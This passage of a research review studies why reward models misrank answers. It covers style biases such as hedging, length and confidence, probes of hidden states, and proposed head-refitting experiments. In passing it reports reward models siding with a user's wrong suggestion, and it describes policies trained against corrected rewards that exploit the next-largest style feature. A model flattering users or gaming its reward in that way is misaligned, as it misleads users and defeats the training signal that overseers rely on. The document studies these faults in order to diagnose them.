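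Some of this is built into the method, because p points along the average difference between hedged and direct answers, so nulling p makes the average score gap zero on the examples used to build it. The method doesn't guarantee that the remaining preference will depend on whether the model got the question right. Fein and colleagues take this dependence as a sign that the head responds to the model's own uncertainty, but DeBERTa shows the same dependence while ranking answers at chance. A hedge might just weaken the answer's own effect on the score, which would hurt answers that the model favours and help those that it doesn't. The recovered accuracy is therefore better evidence than this dependence that the head uses correctness.

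The fixed sentences rule out most differences in style, but a correct answer may still be more familiar or plausible than a wrong one, and w could be responding to that rather than to truth.

### Confidence and length

A style direction may carry useful information as well as bias. In another test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the answers. A well-calibrated reward model should prefer the high label on questions it answers correctly, so they measured the rank correlation between the preferred label and correctness. Nulling the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half of the component along those directions left Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35. Its preference for confident labels partly reflected which answers were right, so removing all of it made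 the model less calibrated.

Even the direction of the length bias varies, sometimes favoring longer solutions and sometimes shorter ones. The researchers took correct solutions of about 171 words and incorrect solutions of about 184 words to grade-school math problems, then had a language model expand the correct ones to about 477 words. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model ranked the correct solution first.

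| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose, after nulling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The old model rewarded length and the newer ones penalized it. Developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overshoot. A reward head therefore has no fixed taste for long answers. The direction of a style bias depends on what the training data rewarded, just as the labels described earlier explain why many models favour confidence. (Some of the penalty may also be deserved, if the expansion introduced mistakes into the reasoning.)

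DeBERTa's 83.7 percent also shows how a style bias can pass for knowledge. With length nulled, its accuracy fell back to about chance.

Removing a reward model's bias toward a feature helps only when the answers being compared differ in that feature. In best-of-N sampling with 64 candidate solutions per math problem, nulling length raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8 to 36.4 percent but changed the newer models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The newer models' scores already had almost no correlation with length within each set of candidates.

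Training against a reward corrected for one bias can introduce another. Lamparth (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, reports that a length penalty during RLHF shortened a language model's answers as intended, but also made it overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. If correctness has little weight in the reward, removing the largest style feature may only lead the model to exploit the next largest one. Lamparth also proves that a successful correction and such a substitution can give identical results in every test on a fixed set of answers, so good accuracy after nulling doesn't show that the reward is safe to optimize.

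### Faults that a style direction does not capture

Nulling has an equivalent form that edits the head. Removing p from h gives the same scores as leaving h alone and replacing w with w − (w·p)p. Liu, Bo and colleagues used this form on their eight reward models, with several directions at once. (Fitting an entirely new head to different labels is a separate experiment.)

The test has 784 pairs from law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys wrote or revised the good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to include one fault, such as a fake authority or a missing step in the reasoning. Another 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark. In one category, the faulty answer omitted necessary caveats. The eight models preferred the properly hedged answer in 21 to 77 percent of these pairs, with two models below 50 percent. The preference for directness therefore varies between models on realistic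 text too.

For each model, the researchers chose the three or four categories with the worst results in the professional pairs and removed the corresponding directions from w. Accuracy on new pairs from those categories rose by more than 20 percentage points on average. The researchers also tested a general style direction, estimated by comparing the longest and shortest good answers. Removing this direction alone lowered average accuracy in the chosen categories by 0.8 points, while removing the full directions raised it by 16.7, so the heads were not simply rewarding elaborate writing.

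In the main results, however, Liu and colleagues multiplied the component by a factor between 1.10 and 2.50, depending on the model, before subtracting it. Any factor above 1 reverses the component's sign instead of just removing it. If the old weight was positive, a factor of 2.50 makes the new head penalize the faulty direction one and a half times as strongly as the old head rewarded it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from teaching the head to detect these faults, and not from uncovering a judgement that it already contained.

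### Siding with the user

The bias toward agreeing with the user is harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took the questions on which each reward model ranked the correct answer highest and added a suggestion from the user to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is Sydney." When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models still favored it in 24 to 63 percent of cases. Skywork-Qwen-8B had the lowest rate and DeBERTa the highest, but AllenAI-Llama-8B, a recent model, reached 58 percent.

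These models had just ranked the same questions correctly, which suggests that agreement outweighs correctness much as directness does. If so, nulling the direction from disagreement to agreement should help. This reduced siding with a wrong user in many cases, but it had serious side effects. In Skywork-Qwen-8B on BigBench, a collection of reasoning tasks, the rate of siding with a wrong user fell from 36.5 to 16.0 percent. But among questions the model had originally ranked wrongly, the share it corrected after a correct suggestion also fell, from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost most of the benefit of correct suggestions on all four question sets, and on the math questions its rate of siding with a wrong user rose from 75.6 to 88.7 percent.

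The direction represents agreement, whether or not the user is right. To fix only the harmful cases, the head would need a signal that separates agreeing with a correct claim from agreeing with a false one. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find this signal in the top hidden state. The classifiers' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models, compared with 0.81 to 1.00 for telling hedged from direct answers. After they removed one direction for hedging, the AUC for hedging fell to 0.52–0.56, so that direction held most of the linear information about hedging.

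The low AUC for agreement fits the weak-encoding explanation better than the readout explanation, at least for prompts that contain the user's opinion. The backbone processes that opinion before the answer, so a false claim about Sydney could change what the last hidden state encodes about correctness, as well as adding a signal for agreement. But these classifiers compared answers to different questions, and the hidden states might separate true answers from false ones more clearly within a single question.

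## The case that the encoded correctness is too weak to use

Nulling the hedging direction restored the rankings of four recent reward models on short answers that differed only in the fact or number they gave. The weak-encoding explanation could still hold for harder questions. On a competition math problem or a long program, the backbone may never have computed which answer is right, and a probe that seems to detect correctness may be detecting something else.

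### What a probe can detect instead

A probe that seems to detect correctness may instead be detecting the difficulty of the question. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) had Qwen3-8B work through 750 easy and 750 hard math problems and trained probes on its hidden states to predict whether the final answer would be right. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.84. The model solved 85.1 percent of the easy problems and 32.1 percent of the hard ones, so about 73 percent of its correct answers and 18 percent of its incorrect ones came from the easy group. Predicting correctness from the group alone would therefore give an AUC of about 0.77. Within the groups, the probe's AUC was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, both well above chance, but difficulty also varies within each group. David also stopped every solution at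 512 tokens, so the probe may partly have predicted which solutions were short enough to finish.

Question difficulty can't help a reward model rank two answers to the same question, because it is the same for both. A probe that detected only difficulty could have an AUC of 0.77 across questions but a pairwise accuracy of 50 percent on answers to the same question. An AUC that pools different questions may therefore overstate what a reward head could use to rank answers.

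A probe can also detect plausibility, or how much an answer resembles true statements in general. Plausibility helps separate right answers from wrong ones when the wrong ones are odd, such as a negated truism or a town that nobody has heard of. It would not help rule out Sydney as the capital of Australia, because Sydney is a very plausible answer.

The third alternative is surface form. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small language models to write the conclusions of logical arguments, then tried to predict which conclusions were correct. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes on the hidden states. With labels from a keyword rule, the AUC on new material was 0.870 for the text features and 0.856 for the probe. With stricter labels from two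 strong language models, it was 0.947 for the text features and 0.818 for the probe on a 4-billion-parameter model. Adding the hidden states to the text features did not improve the predictions. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so a reader could spot many of the errors without knowing any logic.

The keyword labels were also flawed, counting 15.7 percent of the conclusions as correct when the stricter judges accepted 5.5 percent. A keyword rule depends partly on an answer's wording, so a probe that detects wording will match its labels, even on new topics. The human ratings behind MRMBench may have a similar problem.

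Finally, a probe can learn the task from its own labels, since it can fit a few thousand examples as easily as a reward head can. Testing it on new examples reveals plain memorization, unless the same answers or templates recur in the test set.

### Controls for probes

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, measure how well a probe can learn random labels. To apply this to correctness, researchers could give each answer a random label that stays the same wherever the answer appears, so that "Canberra" might always count as wrong and "Lima" as right. They would train the usual probe on these labels and test it on new questions with the same answers. If the probe does almost as well on the random labels as on real correctness, its accuracy on real correctness could come from memorizing answers.

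A text-only baseline is a classifier that uses the answer's text, such as its word counts or an embedding from a separate model, but not the reward model's hidden states. If it is as accurate as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the backbone computed anything about correctness. A related control is to run the answer through the backbone without the question. "The answer is Sydney" is neither true nor false on its own, so a probe that still classifies it as wrong must be using something other than correctness.

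Researchers can also train a probe on one domain, such as geography, and test it on another, such as chemistry. If the probe still works, it is less likely to be relying on topic-specific cues. Failure is harder to interpret, because a head trained on both domains could use a different direction for each.

Style-matched pairs, such as "The answer is Canberra" and "The answer is Sydney", can still differ in plausibility. A stricter design makes every answer right for one question and wrong for another. For example, Sydney is wrong when the question asks for Australia's capital and right when it asks for the largest city, and the reverse is true of Canberra. Across the two questions, a classifier that uses only the answer can't exceed 50 percent accuracy.

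### A model that always answers yes

Villuri and colleagues applied most of these controls in their main experiment. They used 600 logical arguments, built from 30 patterns of deduction in 20 topics each. They gave a language model the premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer only YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. The conclusion was valid in half of the 1,200 trials. In the rest, it contained a single change of meaning, usually a negation but sometimes a swap of two names. Because the answers were single words, their length and formatting could not reveal whether they were correct.

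Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50 percent. The researchers trained linear probes on its hidden states from 29 patterns of deduction and tested them on a thirtieth, holding out each pattern in turn. The probes reached an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for counting the words shared by premises and conclusion and 0.642 for a separate text encoder.

Part of the probe's success came from plausibility. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, because many of the altered sentences sounded wrong on their own. For negated conclusions, it reached 0.933 without premises. But when the false conclusion was a grammatical sentence with two roles exchanged, the probe scored only 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them, so the network must have compared the conclusion with the premises in these cases.

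The researchers then looked for the point at which this information was lost. To choose between YES and NO, a language model in effect computes a margin

$$m = u \cdot h$$

where h is the final hidden state and u is the difference between the output layer's weight vectors for the two words. The model answers YES when m is positive. This margin, with no probe and no training, had an AUC of 0.887. Valid conclusions usually got higher margins than invalid ones, but the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even the lowest was positive and the model always answered YES.

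Moving the threshold, a single number fitted on the other patterns of deduction, raised accuracy to 81.0 percent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also raised it to about 81 percent, mostly by shifting the average margin to the threshold. The order of the trials stayed largely the same. The 0.6B model already had an offset before instruction tuning, so preference training didn't create it.

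The larger models did not have this problem with the threshold, and their margins were nearly as informative as their probes. The table shows accuracy in percent and AUCs, with differences calculated from unrounded values.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| AUC of the model's own margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
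| Difference between probe and margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

(The 8B model lost accuracy mainly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.)

The remaining difference is small but probably real. On the 82 trials the 4B model got wrong, a probe trained on other patterns of deduction gave the right verdict 63.4 percent of the time. But most of what looked like hidden knowledge was already available in the model's output.

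Villuri and colleagues use the two AUCs to distinguish three causes of failure when a model's written answers are no better than chance.

| Cause | Output margin | Best probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad threshold | High AUC | High AUC | Changing one number |
| Misaligned readout | AUC near 0.5 | High AUC | Reading the hidden states along another direction |
| Absent information | Low AUC | Low AUC | Nothing that relies on the same hidden states |

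In a second task, an ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model has to say whether a stated final position is right. Every false position was the true end of some other path, so a probe that saw only the position scored 0.500. On paths of four to six moves, the 0.6B model's margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe of the model had 0.581. On paths of two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.587 and 0.704. The model apparently kept track of the ant for only a few moves, so on longer paths it encoded little about correctness for a probe to find.

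### What changes when a model compares two answers

Villuri and colleagues did not test reward models, but some of their reasoning carries over because the margin u·h has the same form as a reward head's score, w·h + b. The problem of a bad threshold does not carry over, because a constant added to both scores cancels when a reward model compares two answers. Even the model that always answers YES would do fairly well if it only had to compare margins, since it gives a randomly chosen valid conclusion a higher margin than a randomly chosen invalid one 88.7 percent of the time. The constant would matter only if developers used the score on its own, for example to keep every answer that scores above 2.

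The remaining explanations for the wrong ranking of Canberra and Sydney are a misaligned readout and weak information. An offset that applies only to some answers, such as a bonus for bold type, does not cancel, but it is part of w and so counts as misalignment. A head in which style outweighs correctness is only partly misaligned.

Larger models read out their own verdicts almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence about reward heads. The vectors for YES and NO come from pretraining on enormous amounts of text, in which the right use of those words often depends on what is true. A reward head's w usually starts random and learns from far fewer labels, many of which reward something other than correctness. Misalignment is therefore more likely in a reward head than in a language model's output layer.

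A readout can also rank pairs backwards, which is a larger error than a poor angle. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin in one setting had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. Reversing the margin's sign would fix this, but changing the threshold would not. Some reward models in *JudgeBreak* similarly ranked creative writing mostly backwards.

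The probe reached its AUC of 0.964 at layer 18, in the middle of the network. A standard reward head reads the final layer, so it could use what the probe found only if the information was still present there.

### Self-knowledge about facts and mathematics

If a network encodes whether an answer is right, it should also encode some information about which questions it can answer. Several studies test this by probing the hidden state at the end of a question, before the model has written anything. These probes show where networks have information about their own knowledge, but they can't show directly what a reward head could use, because that hidden state is identical for both answers in a pair.

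In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) studied six language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe was the difference between the average hidden state for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the average for the others. After training on trivia questions, the probe had an AUC of 0.73 to 0.88 on questions asking which country a city is in, but 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

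The same probe scored between 0.78 and 0.86 on simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so its weakness is on problems that take several steps, not on arithmetic in general. The hidden states still contain some information about success on GSM8K, since probes trained and tested on the same dataset did reasonably well on all of the datasets. But the direction that predicts success on trivia differs from the one that predicts it on word problems. This suggests that training a reward model on labels that favour true facts would do little to improve its ranking of math solutions.

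The study also included a text-only baseline, a classifier that received embeddings of the questions from a separate model. It predicted success on trivia better than the probe did for five of the six models, but it did much worse on new kinds of question (its AUC on the sums was between 0.34 and 0.53). The probe therefore used information about the model's own knowledge that transferred better than the wording of the questions.

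In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues asked whether this information is specific to the model. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained some probes to predict a model's success from its own hidden states and others to predict it from a different model's. On complete test sets, both kinds of probe performed about equally well. The models matched in correctness on about 75 to 80 percent of questions, so a probe could predict one model's success by detecting which questions were easy for the other.

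To remove this overlap, the researchers tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states had a consistent advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On math questions, they had no consistent advantage, and on one of the two math datasets the other model's hidden states were usually the better predictor.

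The advantage on facts, often given as about 5 percent, is a share of the gap between the other model's AUC and a perfect 1. In a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model for comparison, the largest gain in AUC for the three original models, averaged over layers, was 0.034. That closed 6.8 percent of the gap, which implies that the AUC rose from about 0.50 to 0.53. By the same calculation, the AUC of a model's own probe on factual questions never exceeded about 0.57 in that test. Once shared difficulty is removed, the hidden state at the end of a question contains very little information about whether the model will answer correctly, even for facts.

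In mathematics, other models' hidden states predict a model's success as well as its own do, which is what one would expect if the probes mainly detect how hard a problem is. This result doesn't rule out that a network has information about whether a particular solution is right once it has read that solution.

### What one pass through the network can compute

A reward model with a plain linear head scores an answer in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps. Each layer can build on the ones below it, but the number of layers is fixed. To check a final answer given without working, the backbone would have to solve the problem within those layers, even when the problem is hard. The small model in the ant task failed to keep track of four moves.

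A worked solution makes correctness easier to judge, because the backbone can check each step at the tokens where it appears. The results of those checks still have to reach the last token. Researchers disagree about whether reward models do such checking or use something simpler.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that judging whether an answer to a math problem is correct takes symbolic verification, which a Bradley-Terry model cannot carry out. On this account, the model instead learns a visible substitute, such as how detailed the solution is. This would explain a preference for elaborate wrong solutions without any fault in the head, but the paper does not measure whether it is the cause. The experiments by Fein and colleagues count against the strong version of the argument, since the newer models they tested usually ranked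 a concise correct solution above a slightly longer wrong one.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The study tested mathematics reward models trained on labels of correct and incorrect solutions, so preference labels can't explain the results. Deleting the question and leaving only the solution usually changed the scores little. Swapping in a different question changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the original question with random ones changed them even more, especially on grade-school problems.

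Deleting the question also did little harm to best-of-N sampling. Across four math benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.4 percent accuracy without a reward model. Accuracy rose to 66.5 percent when a reward model chose among 16 solutions, and to 66.1 percent when it chose without seeing the question. Most of the gain therefore came from properties of the solutions alone.

Xu and colleagues conclude that these reward models assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem. A coherent solution to the wrong problem would then score well. But a worked solution usually repeats the question's numbers and goal, so deleting the question may remove little information. Changing the numbers had a larger effect, which also shows that the reward models do compare the question and solution when they can. The results are consistent with a network that detects inconsistency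 fairly well. Inconsistency is useful evidence of error in mathematics, but detecting it is a weaker test than checking the answer.

If one pass computes too little, letting the model reason before it scores should help. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents LatentRM, a reward model that does this. A language model first writes an evaluation of all the candidate answers, with criteria and a provisional score for each. A copy of the model with a linear head then reads the answers and the evaluation, and computes each reward from the hidden state just before the corresponding written score. Training rewards the first model for evaluations that make the head's ranking match the labels.

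Lee and colleagues compared LatentRM with two baselines, all using Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One baseline is an ordinary scalar reward model trained on the same data as LatentRM. The other is the untuned starting model, prompted to reason and then write its scores. The table shows percent accuracy on RM-Bench and on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers to challenging, reasoning-heavy prompts.

| | Scalar model | Untuned model, reasoning first | LatentRM |
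|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, math | 71.1 | 85.0 | 90.9 |
| RM-Bench, code | 65.0 | 65.5 | 66.8 |
| PPE, competition math | 76.1 | 89.0 | 92.7 |
| PPE, graduate-level science | 58.4 | 61.7 | 70.0 |
| PPE, programs | 59.5 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
| PPE, following instructions | 64.1 | 53.2 | 55.4 |

In mathematics, the untuned model beat the trained scalar model by about 13 points just by writing out its reasoning. The scalar model had trained on tens of thousands of labeled preference examples, but that training did not make up for the lack of this extra computation. Writing out reasoning hardly helped on code, and it made results worse on following instructions.

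Reasoning also reduced the influence of style. On RM-Bench, the scalar model was right on 86.7 percent of pairs when style favoured the correct answer and 61.6 percent when it favoured the wrong one. LatentRM was right on 83.5 and 81.3 percent, respectively. When style was equal, accuracy rose only from 78.7 percent with the scalar model to 83.6 percent with LatentRM. This pattern is expected if correctness is weakly encoded, as the earlier calculation with a noisy encoding showed.

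Three factors besides reasoning could have contributed to the gap. The scalar model scored each answer alone, while LatentRM received all the candidates together and could use, for example, the fact that several reached the same result. Each figure also comes from a single training run. Finally, the scalar model's head may have been misaligned, so that its hidden states contained more information about correctness than its scores did.

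The logic experiment shows that this last possibility is serious. When Villuri and colleagues let the 0.6B model reason for up to 2,048 tokens, its accuracy rose from 50 to 90.2 percent. A probe on the hidden states from a single pass without reasoning was right 89.8 percent of the time. The hidden states therefore already encoded the verdict, but someone who saw only the improvement could have concluded that the model needed the extra computation. The study by Lee and colleagues did not include a correctness probe on its scalar model, so we can't tell how much of the 20-point gain in mathematics came from new information.

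When LatentRM's written scores ranked answers wrongly, its linear head often recovered the right order from the hidden states for the same text. Wang and colleagues studied judges that reason in text before choosing an answer. On human preference data, typically 20 to 30 percent of the judges' correct choices came with a flawed critique, as measured by how well it matched critiques written by humans. Reasoning before scoring therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoning determines the score.

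### Hidden knowledge in generating models

Research on language models that write answers gives a reason to doubt that the encoded information is too weak to use. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad and colleagues probed the tokens that contain the exact answer, such as "Canberra" in a longer sentence, and reported that models sometimes encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman and colleagues scored candidate answers to factual questions from the model's hidden states and from the probabilities it gives to the words. Villuri and colleagues cite their result as a relative gap of 40 percent in favour of the hidden states. David recounts that in some cases the correct answer ranked highest internally, but the model systematically failed to produce it.

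The second study's setup closely resembles a reward model's task. It scores answers that someone else could have written, and it compares candidates for the same question, so question difficulty can't explain the gap. Its internal scorer works roughly like a reward head trained on correctness. A language model's hidden states therefore appear to support a much better ranking of factual answers than its usual output does.

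A difference in tasks may explain why the gap of 40 percent is so far from the 0.008 that Villuri and colleagues measured at 8 billion parameters. In the logic task, the prompt contained the premises and the model had to answer YES or NO about a stated conclusion. In factual recall, the model has to find the answer in what it learned during pretraining, and the probability it gives a phrase depends on how common the wording is as well as on whether it is true. A model might therefore give "Sydney" a high probability because the wording is common, and still encode that Canberra is the capital.

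Two further findings limit what a better reward head could recover, even for facts. First, according to Ashuach and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues found that information about truthfulness is concentrated in specific tokens. The backbone could therefore encode at "Sydney" that the answer is wrong without passing this on to the last token. A probe at "Sydney" could then detect the error, but no reward head that reads only the last token could.

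Ashuach and colleagues also cite Chi and colleagues (2025), who found that when a model makes an error because it recalls something false, its hidden states look just like those for a correct answer. A backbone that had learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia would presumably encode that answer as true, and neither a probe nor a reward head could then detect the error.

### Where each explanation is stronger

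The readout explanation is strongest for short factual answers to questions that the backbone can answer. Fein and colleagues restored correct rankings by removing a single direction, a probe trained on trivia transfers to other kinds of fact, and the hidden-knowledge studies find more knowledge in the hidden states than in the output. If a recent reward model ranks a confident answer of Sydney first when asked for the capital of Australia, it has very probably encoded something about the right answer, but style has outweighed it in the score.

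The weak-encoding explanation is more plausible for obscure facts, because the backbone may never have learned the fact or may have learned it wrongly. Ashuach and colleagues report AUCs close to 0.5 on questions that divide models of similar size, which suggests that correctness may be poorly encoded for such facts. Developers also have the most trouble labeling questions about them, so the same answers may be poorly labeled too.

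The case is even stronger for multi-step mathematics. Success on trivia barely predicts success on word problems, reward models trained on correctness labels mostly don't need the question, and reasoning before scoring brings large gains. None of these findings shows that the signal is absent. Scalar reward models rank math solutions well above chance, and the 0.6B model in the logic task had encoded what it seemed to need 2,048 tokens to work out. But the readout explanation lacks comparable support in mathematics, because the experiments that match styles and compare answers to the same question have so far mostly used short factual answers.

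The question is least settled for code. LatentRM's reasoning raised accuracy on RM-Bench's code pairs by less than 2 points, to 66.8 percent, so neither a single pass nor a long written evaluation gave this 4-billion-parameter model much information about which program works. For some programs, running them is the surest way to find out.

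## Testing the two explanations by refitting the head

Preference training fits the backbone and the head to the same labels, so a wrong ranking alone doesn't show whether the backbone or the head caused the error. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by freezing the backbone and fitting new heads to its hidden states with different labels.

### The experiment

The experiment needs a trained reward model and several thousand pairs of answers, where an independent check has marked one answer in each pair right and the other wrong. Human or AI judges also say which answer in each pair they prefer. The researchers fit two linear heads to the frozen model's hidden states at the last token, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The preference head learns from the judges' choices and the correctness head from the results of the check. The two heads are otherwise trained in the same way, on the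 same number of pairs.

The comparison requires a new preference head because the reward model's original head learned from different pairs, usually many more of them, while the backbone was also changing. Comparing the original head with the correctness head would confuse the effect of the labels with the effects of these other differences.

Both heads then take two tests, ranking answers from domains that neither has seen. In the style-balanced test, the correct answer is more polished in half of the pairs. In the style-opposed test, the wrong answer is always more polished, as in the Canberra and Sydney example. The training pairs must also be balanced for style, or the correctness head could succeed in training by learning to reward formatting.

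If the readout explanation is right, the correctness head should do well in both tests and the preference head should do much worse, especially when style opposes correctness. If the weak-encoding explanation is right, the correctness head should also do poorly. In the two numerical cases from earlier, the correctness head is right 100 percent of the time in the first and about 72 percent in the second. The preference heads perform almost identically on pairs where style opposes correctness, with 0 and 2 percent right.

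If the correctness head performs poorly, the backbone may never have encoded correctness, or it may have lost it during preference training. To find out which, the researchers fit another correctness head to the language model that the reward model was trained from. The table shows how to interpret the four possible combinations of results from the two correctness heads, assuming that the preference head fails.

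| Correctness head on the starting model | Correctness head on the reward model | Likely reason for the preference head's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The information survived training, but the preference labels didn't teach the head to use it |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | Training made correctness easier to read, but the head still doesn't use it enough |
| Accurate | Inaccurate | Preference training erased the information or made it harder to read |
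| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The top layer never encoded correctness clearly enough |

The first two rows support the readout explanation, and the last two support the weak-encoding explanation. The result in the third row would also be a reason for developers to change how they train the backbone, since a new head alone would not help.

### Making the comparison fair

Equal numbers of pairs don't make the two sets of labels equally informative. Suppose judges choose the correct answer with probability q. On average, the gap between preferred and rejected answers along the correctness direction is then 2q − 1 times the gap between right and wrong answers, while the sampling noise stays about the same. To estimate that direction equally well, the preference head needs about

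$$\frac{1}{(2q-1)^2}$$

times as many pairs. At q = 0.6 this is 25 times as many, so 4,000 preference labels contain about as much information on correctness as 160 verified ones.

The preference head could therefore do worse simply because its labels are noisy. To test this, the researchers train a third head on the verified labels after flipping 40 percent of them at random. These labels match the truth as often as the preference labels do, but their errors are unrelated to style. If the third head does much better than the preference head, the judges' taste in style explains the preference head's poor performance. If it does just as badly, the preference labels may contain too little information about correctness for that number of pairs.

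A correctness head can also overfit a few thousand pairs, so researchers should add a penalty on large weights and repeat the fit with more pairs. If accuracy is still rising at the largest sample, the hidden states may encode more than the head has learned to use. Replacing the linear head with a small neural network would test for information that a linear head cannot use.

The usual controls for probes apply here too, because a correctness head is itself a probe.

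### Last-layer retraining in image classifiers

Refitting only the last layer is an established technique in image classification. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) applied it to classifiers that had learned a shortcut. In the training images of one dataset, Waterbirds, 95 percent of waterbirds appear over water and 95 percent of landbirds over land. Ordinary classifiers learn to rely on the background and make many mistakes on birds that appear over the less usual one.

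Kirichenko and colleagues kept the backbone and fitted a new last layer to a small set of images with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from about 75 to 93 percent. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the shortcut is the person's sex, it rose from about 47 to 88 percent. The backbones had encoded the right feature well, and the original last layers had given it too little weight.

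This shows that the readout explanation can be true of a neural network, but reward models differ from the Waterbirds classifier in two ways. First, the Waterbirds labels are correct even for the exceptions, so the classifier relies on the background only because it nearly always matches the bird, whereas preference labels can reward the shortcut itself. Second, a bird's shape is visible in the image, while the correctness of a math solution may depend on a calculation that the backbone never carried out.

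Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) later found limits even for images. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, they tested the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group while leaving the classifier susceptible to the shortcut. Balancing the groups also requires knowing the shortcut in advance. A reward model's developer could, for example, balance length and bold type but miss a cue nobody had thought of.

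### A linear reward model trained on correctness

Some of the closest evidence for language models comes from *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They read the hidden states of the model that wrote the answers, not those of a reward model, so their results are relevant to the refit of the starting model.

In a preliminary experiment, Guo and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt competition problems from the MATH dataset. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in each solution and reduced the average to 50 numbers. They then fitted one linear classifier per layer to predict from these numbers whether a solution was correct. At every layer, the classifier was right about 80 percent of the time on held-out solutions. Always guessing the same label would probably score little more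 than 50 percent, since a single sample from this model was correct 47.2 percent of the time in the main experiments.

The early layers do as well as the late ones, which is suspicious. The classifiers may be picking up the problem's difficulty, the solution's length or signs that the model got stuck.

Best-of-N sampling is a better test, because all the candidates answer the same problem. For this, Guo and colleagues built SWIFT, a linear reward model that reads every token. It joins the hidden states from all layers at token t into one long vector, and computes a reward rₜ and a weight gₜ between 0 and 1 from it. The score of the whole solution is the weighted average

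$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters when used with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Guo and colleagues trained it on verified correctness, using eight solutions to each of 6,000 problems per dataset. They also trained a version on Llama's logits, the values it converts into next-token probabilities. The table shows the percentage of 500 MATH problems for which the highest-scoring of 64 solutions was correct. Skywork is the 8-billion-parameter reward model that Nadaf analyzed.

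| Model writing the solutions | One sample | Skywork | SWIFT on logits | SWIFT on all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0 | 48.8 | 50.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 53.4 | 55.8 | 62.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.0 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 62.8 |

The row for Llama-3.1-8B comes closest to the proposed experiment, because Skywork started from that model. A readout trained on correctness labels from the original model's hidden states scored 62.6 percent, compared with 53.4 percent for Skywork, the preference-trained reward model. This suggests that Skywork's score leaves out information in the starting model's hidden states that helps to rank solutions.

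The logit results complicate this. The logits are a linear function of the top hidden state after normalization, so a linear readout of them can use only what the top layer contains, which is also where a standard reward head reads. This readout did slightly better than Skywork on the two Llama models and worse on Ministral. With 500 problems, each figure has a sampling error of about 2 points, so training on correctness labels shows no clear advantage at the top layer. Most of SWIFT's lead on the Llama models depends on access to lower layers. A version of SWIFT that read only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama still reached 60.0 percent.

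Logits are also an awkward input because they have one value for every word in the vocabulary, so this version may underestimate what the top layer contains. But if the pattern holds, refitting the head on the top layer would recover little in mathematics, while a head that read several layers could recover more.

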